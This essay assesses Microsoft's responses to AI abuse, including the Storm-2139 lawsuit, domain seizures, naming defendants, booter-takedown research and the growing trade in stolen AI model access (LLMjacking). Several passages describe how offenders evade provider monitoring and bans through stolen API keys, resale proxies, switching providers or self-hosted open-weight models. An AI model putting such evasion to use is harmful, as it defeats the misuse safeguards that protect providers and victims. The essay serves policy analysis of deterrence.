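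These requests are hard to apply to AI abuse. Safe havens are a problem here too, since most of the named Storm-2139 defendants also seemed to be out of reach of the American police. But a government is unlikely to sanction another country because one of its residents sold access to an image generator. Masada's requests suit these cases better. In January 2025 he said Microsoft was advocating new laws to give authorities the tools to fight AI abuse, and in the RaccoonO365 announcement he asked governments to align their cybercrime laws and speed up prosecutions across borders. Faster prosecution could make arrest more likely, at least in countries that want to cooperate.

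### Preventing misuse before anyone is punished

Hogan-Burney gave her most detailed advice on AI misuse in *From capability to responsibility*, which Microsoft published in May 2026. She wrote it after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could speed up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. This ability helps both defenders trying to fix flaws and attackers trying to exploit them.

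Her first recommendation on misuse was to test models before release. She argued that standard safety benchmarks aren't enough because a realistic attacker would have the model reason through several steps and use other software. She favoured evaluations that combine technical tests with an analysis of likely threats, and wanted developers to work on them with organisations that track national-security risks. If a test shows that a model would help attackers too much, the developer can strengthen its safeguards or restrict access before releasing it.

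The next measure is phased access, which lets a small group use a model before everyone else. Hogan-Burney's example was Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access under controlled conditions. They can look for flaws and repair them before criminals get the same capability. Early access only helps if the defenders fix the flaws in time, and much of her post is about speeding up repairs.

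She wrote that after a model is released, the organisations that run it are often best placed to notice misuse, so they should monitor for it, limit the damage and share what they learn. She also asked governments to encourage companies to work together to "restrict access for identified threat actors". Otherwise, someone banned by one provider can open an account with another.

Testing and phased access are meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from offenders, while monitoring and bans are meant to stop them once they have started. None of these measures depends much on fear. Customers who value their accounts might behave better if they know the provider is watching, but Hogan-Burney didn't make that argument. Her post doesn't mention lawsuits or arrests, but its subject is the security of advanced models, so the omission doesn't mean she has lost faith in legal action. Still, if offenders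 are as persistent as Microsoft believes, prevention is a sensible priority because it can work on people who aren't afraid.

Banning a known offender does little if he returns with a stolen API key, as in the Storm-2139 case. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that more sophisticated attackers may move to open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Sharing information among providers can help against attackers who switch services, but nobody can revoke access to a model that an attacker runs on his own computer. Lawsuits could help with stolen keys if discovery reveals who is using them.

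### Microsoft's interest in this arrangement

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view of the problem because it sells both AI and protection against attackers who use AI. An interviewer in *Microsoft at Deutsche Bank's 2025 Technology Conference* (2025) said it had nearly 1.5 million security customers. Calling offenders relentless gives customers a reason to buy protection, and Hogan-Burney's May post recommends "trusted cloud environments", which Microsoft sells. This description of offenders also makes a failed safeguard look more like the criminals' achievement than the provider's mistake. Asking the police to do more moves part of the cost of AI abuse to taxpayers.

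The best reply is that the claim about governments would be true whoever made it. Few people would want a company to have the power to arrest people, and Microsoft holds evidence that the police would struggle to get elsewhere. Some of Hogan-Burney's recommendations would even inconvenience Microsoft, since testing and phased access can delay its products.

This reply is convincing about arrests but less so about prevention. Hogan-Burney asked governments to encourage cooperation between companies, but in her post she proposed no penalty for a provider that releases a model too early or neglects to monitor it. A government could agree with everything she said about the police and still decide that providers need stricter rules.

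Company referrals also affect which cases reach the police. The call centres impersonated Microsoft, RaccoonO365 stole Microsoft passwords, and EvilTokens exploited Outlook accounts, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*. Companies naturally investigate crimes against their own customers, and the police can turn a referral down. But people harmed through a smaller AI provider with no investigators of its own may find it harder to get the same help.

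## Whether lawsuits, seizures and naming deter

Someone who sells stolen AI access from a country that won't extradite him has little reason to fear a lawsuit in Virginia. He can ignore it, because the plaintiff will struggle to collect damages, and he can replace a seized website in about a day. Microsoft will probably never sue him anyway. Its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (June 2026) counts around 40 cases since 2008, or little more than two a year. If such lawsuits deterred people, a sceptic would expect the trade in resold model access to have shrunk since the Storm-2139 case, but it has grown. Judges also grant seizure orders after hearing only one side, and innocent people can lose their websites.

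This argument seems mostly right about whether legal action frightens offenders, but it is less convincing about whether legal action disrupts their work. The growth of the trade is also weaker evidence than it appears.

### Reaching defendants abroad

Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. His evidence came mostly from policing and prisons, but the same reasoning suggests that a lawsuit like the one over Storm-2139 may be a weak deterrent. The millions of dollars that Microsoft could claim would make the punishment harsher, though hardly at all if nobody pays, and would not make people more likely to be caught.

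Microsoft says its Digital Crimes Unit typically pursues only the most serious or persistent offenders. The biggest seller in a market therefore runs a much higher risk of legal action than you would guess from the number of cases, while a small seller can reasonably expect the unit to leave him alone. Lawsuits might discourage people from growing too big but not from starting.

The case against Storm-1152, the Vietnamese sellers of fraudulent Microsoft accounts, shows how easily defendants can ignore a court. Microsoft served the three named defendants by email and through a notice on a website, but none of them appeared in court. On 29 August 2024 a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York signed an *Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, which banned them from creating or selling such accounts. The order also required Cloudflare, two domain registries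 and two hosting companies to keep the group from controlling five web domains, which they could do without the defendants' cooperation.

Google's lawsuit over Glupteba, a network of infected computers, went differently. In December 2021 a judge in the same New York court granted an emergency order against two men in Russia whom Google accused of running the network. They didn't respond, and the clerk entered a default in February 2022. The men then appeared and, according to SDNY Blog, which covers that court, argued that nobody had served them, that the court lacked jurisdiction and that they had a good defence. Judge Denise Cote set the default aside and let the case proceed.

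Foreign defendants do sometimes take an American civil suit seriously enough to fight it. But these two refused to give depositions while demanding evidence from Google's devices, and said any relevant laptops were with a former employer. Judge Cote found that they had withheld information to avoid liability and "further profit off of the criminal scheme". In November 2022 she punished them with a default judgment and held that Google could recover its legal costs.

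Her opinion also described a settlement offer in which the men asked for $1 million each and a promise that Google would not report them to law enforcement. They apparently saw the lawsuit partly as a chance to make money, but the promise they wanted fits Hogan-Burney's view that criminals fear arrest. The lawsuit did not end the network. The security company Nozomi Networks reported in December 2022 that a new Glupteba campaign had begun that June, while the two men were still fighting the case.

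### How long seizures last

The best measurements of deterrence come from police action against "booters", websites that charge a few dollars to flood someone's site or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of seizures. In December 2022 the FBI took 49 domains from 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters.

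The researchers hosted the warning page that appeared on the seized sites, so they could count the people who still tried to visit. They also had two years of attack records from four sources, including decoy servers and a commercial network monitor. Because attacks vary with the season, they used a statistical model to estimate how many to expect each week, then tested whether actual attacks fell below that number after each wave.

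Attacks fell by an estimated 20–40% after the first wave of takedowns, but the estimates are fairly uncertain. For one set of decoy servers, the estimated fall was about 39% relative to the expected number of attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 62%. For the attacks that booters reported on their own websites, it was only 13%. Attacks also dropped significantly in two of the four datasets around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so the holidays may explain part of the decline. The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect.

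The seizures badly damaged many booter businesses but did little lasting damage to the market. A seized domain is easy to replace. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never did. All 11 from the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. But the replacement sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most had almost the same name. Attacks seem to have recovered mainly because smaller services opened, while two major booters survived both waves.

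In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They saw only a temporary reduction in attacks after the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018. One booter quickly carried on under a new domain.

There was some evidence of fear during the later campaign. Vu and colleagues quote an operator who said, the day after the first seizures, that his illegal income was risky and that more police action was coming. If he meant it and quit, that was specific deterrence. On a popular hacking forum, people seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and the belief that booters were legal had become less common. But the researchers had only a few such posts. The campaign also included arrests, fake booters run by the police and online warnings, so it can't show what a seizure would do on its own, let alone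 a seizure in a civil case.

An earlier British campaign came closer to testing deterrence alone. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks elsewhere kept rising, though the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. The adverts reached people while they were deciding whether to buy, and many booter customers were young and mistaken about the law. Few such customers are likely to see a complaint filed in Virginia.

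In the Storm-1152 case, Microsoft's sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately after the first seizure in December 2023. That is close to the share of sign-ups Microsoft had been identifying as abusive, which suggests that much of the abuse stopped for a while. Sean Farrell of the Digital Crimes Unit said the group's activity fell to almost zero "for quite some time". The effect looks bigger than in the booter study, perhaps because Storm-1152 dominated its market. But Microsoft has not published weekly figures, so outsiders can't tell how long the fall lasted or how much of it came from the company's technical defences.

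The group rebuilt. It opened a new site called RockCAPTCHA, with videos to help customers, and Microsoft took further legal action in July 2024. Arkose Labs, the security company that worked with Microsoft on the case, saw the group use AI to imitate human behaviour and try to recruit AI engineers, including professors. The group doesn't seem to have been very frightened, since it was seeking specialists to defeat Microsoft's security. Up to seven months of reduced fraud is a good result for one seizure, but it is disruption rather than the "real deterrence" that Farrell claimed.

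Lumma Stealer, password-stealing malware that criminals could rent, recovered faster. In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, and the US Justice Department seized the sites customers used to control the malware. The security company Trend Micro reported that by July the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to roughly its usual level.

There seems to be little research on whether naming cybercriminals deters them, which makes the Lumma case interesting. In autumn 2025, after the seizure, unknown people, probably rivals, published personal details of Lumma's alleged operators. Trend Micro reported that activity then fell and customers moved to competing products such as StealC. The exposure may have done more lasting damage than the seizure. However, someone also reportedly took over the operators' Telegram accounts around the same time, which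 gave customers another reason to leave. Exposure by rivals is also very different from being named in a court filing, because criminals willing to publish a rival's details might do worse.

Even then, many of the customers changed suppliers. By June 2026 Microsoft was taking legal action over StealC and another tool, Amadey, which it linked to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. Vu and colleagues note that arresting individuals may also be ineffective in markets like these, because it helps their competitors. That complicates Hogan-Burney's argument, because even if criminals fear arrest most, their customers can still buy from other sellers.

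*Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' blog post about the study on Light Blue Touchpaper, defends short-lived disruption. Six quieter weeks are useful if they cover Christmas or the school holidays, when attacks are more common. The researchers would also count it as a success if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became a niche service for committed criminals. This is a sensible standard for AI abuse too, and it fits Hogan-Burney's admission that her unit can no longer disrupt whole networks. But it requires Microsoft to keep acting, and about two cases a year can't put much pressure on a market with many small sellers.

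### The trade in resold model access

The trade in stolen access to AI models was already growing before Microsoft sued. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, published in September 2024 by Sysdig, the security company that coined the term for this theft, reported a tenfold rise in requests during July. The number of internet addresses involved had doubled over the first half of that year.

Sysdig looked again at the trade in stolen AI access four weeks after the court unsealed the Storm-2139 complaint. Its *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) mentioned Microsoft's lawsuit and described more than 20 proxies, relay servers like the one Storm-2139 allegedly ran. One sold 30 days of access for $30, and in about four and a half days its customers used almost $50,000 worth of AI at the expense of the owners of the stolen keys. The trade had not collapsed, though four weeks may be too short for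 a lawsuit to change people's behaviour.

Sysdig also found many active communities that used AI models for sexual content and role-playing. Some of these users may be more like the booter customers than professional thieves, so cheap warnings might work on them. Microsoft might deter more of them with adverts where they look for access than with another court filing.

A year after the unsealing, at least one marketplace was selling access openly. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, described a campaign that their company, Pillar Security, observed through honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Cohen and Fogel, a linked marketplace offered access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, accepted PayPal and was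 still running when they published.

This is good evidence that at least one seller felt safe enough to trade in public, but weaker evidence about the effect of Microsoft's lawsuit. The attackers looked mainly for unprotected AI systems that organisations ran themselves, rather than for keys to a service like Microsoft's. Pillar sells protection against such attacks, and it counted attempted attacks on its own decoys, not sales. By late January, most of the traffic came from a separate campaign with different aims.

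The trade kept growing in 2026. In *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 龙 relayed a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who said attacks on AI accounts and computing resources had increased markedly that year. Google's researchers had found access to leading models on sale at discounts of up to 97%, and some sellers promised free replacements if an AI company banned the account. Those sellers seem to treat bans as an ordinary business cost. Sellers who feared prison would probably charge more, although stolen accounts may simply be plentiful enough to sell for very little.

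In November 2026 Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which drew on their work for victims. Sugue (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that some victims had received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. The victims included financial, retail and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. David (2026) noted in *LLMjacking* that some victims' charges reached a total of $1 million, and that Google believed a service selling unlimited access for about $60 a month ran on stolen keys.

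Later that month Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quoted the agency as saying that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. The agency partly blamed the combination of hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The warning matters because it comes from a government agency with no product to sell and connects resellers with attacks on other organisations. But the agency did not say how many of the attacks used resold access.

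All this makes strong general deterrence seem unlikely. If the Storm-2139 case had frightened most potential sellers, access should have become scarcer, more expensive or harder to find, but there is little sign of that almost two years after Microsoft sued.

The lawsuit may still have had an effect. AI models became more useful over the same period, which gave people more reason to steal access. Suppose the trade would have grown fivefold without the lawsuit but grew fourfold with it. The lawsuit would then have made the trade a fifth smaller, and every security company would still have reported rapid growth. Some sellers may also have switched from stealing from Microsoft to stealing from its competitors, which would help only Microsoft.

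To find out, researchers would need regular counts of stolen keys for Microsoft and other providers, starting well before January 2025. They could then check whether abuse of Microsoft's service fell relative to abuse of the others when the case became public. The booter researchers could make a similar comparison because they had collected weekly figures for years. Nobody seems to have published such figures for AI, although the large providers could probably produce them from their own records.

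### Offenders who run their own models

Even if legal action deterred everyone from stealing API keys, that would not stop people who don't need a key. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computer. No provider can then record their requests or close their account, and nobody can take back copies already downloaded.

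Claims like Microsoft's against Storm-2139 probably wouldn't reach someone like this. The police can still arrest him for what he does with the model, and a victim may be able to sue him, but both have to find him without the provider's records. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC considered it almost certain that most threat groups outside the most capable states would focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models. A lawsuit that scared people away from stolen keys could therefore push some of them towards models that nobody monitors.

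The lawsuit probably still stops some casual users by taking away the easy option. Running an open-weight model themselves takes some skill and suitable hardware, which Storm-2139's customers allegedly didn't need. But a committed abuser can do it, and this should become more attractive as the models improve.

### Harm to innocent people

In June 2014 a federal court in Nevada let Microsoft seize more than 20 of No-IP's domains without first hearing from the company, and the seizure went badly wrong. No-IP gives people a fixed web address for a home computer or camera whose numerical address keeps changing. Criminals used some of these addresses to control malware. Microsoft intended to block those addresses and let all other traffic through.

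It failed to do so, and No-IP said that millions of innocent users lost service. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days. In the settlement that July, Microsoft accepted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved in the malware. No-IP said Microsoft had never contacted it before going to court. If so, Microsoft might have achieved most of what it wanted by contacting No-IP first.

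The No-IP case doesn't show that every private seizure is reckless. No-IP was a legitimate business with many honest customers, while the websites seized from Storm-1152 existed to sell fraudulent accounts and ways around security checks. Federal rules also usually require the plaintiff to put up money in case the court finds that it wrongly restrained someone, but that money protects the parties to the case, not thousands of customers who used the same domain. The risk to honest customers is greatest when criminals use the same service, as AI abusers often do with large cloud companies.

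Naming the wrong person in a lawsuit is harder to correct than seizing the wrong domain. A company can return a domain within hours, but it can't make everyone forget an accusation it has withdrawn. In September 2011 Microsoft named a businessman in the Czech Republic in its lawsuit over the Kelihos botnet, then dropped the claims about a month later after concluding that he had not controlled the addresses involved.

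The Storm-2139 case may carry a higher risk of this mistake because some of the tips came from people trying to shift the blame, and a default judgment would do little to catch it. Courts can set a default aside, as happened with the first one against the Glupteba defendants, but an innocent person in Vietnam or Iran would first have to learn about the case, and then probably find and pay an American lawyer.

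There is reason to treat seizure and naming separately. Microsoft can ask a court to take a website from a John Doe without publishing anyone's name, and the evidence that seizures disrupt criminals is much stronger than the evidence that naming deters them. Microsoft could seize the website first and give the suspect's name to the police, as it did with the two American suspects in the Storm-2139 case. If prosecutors brought charges, the name would usually become public anyway, along with evidence that the defendant could challenge in court.
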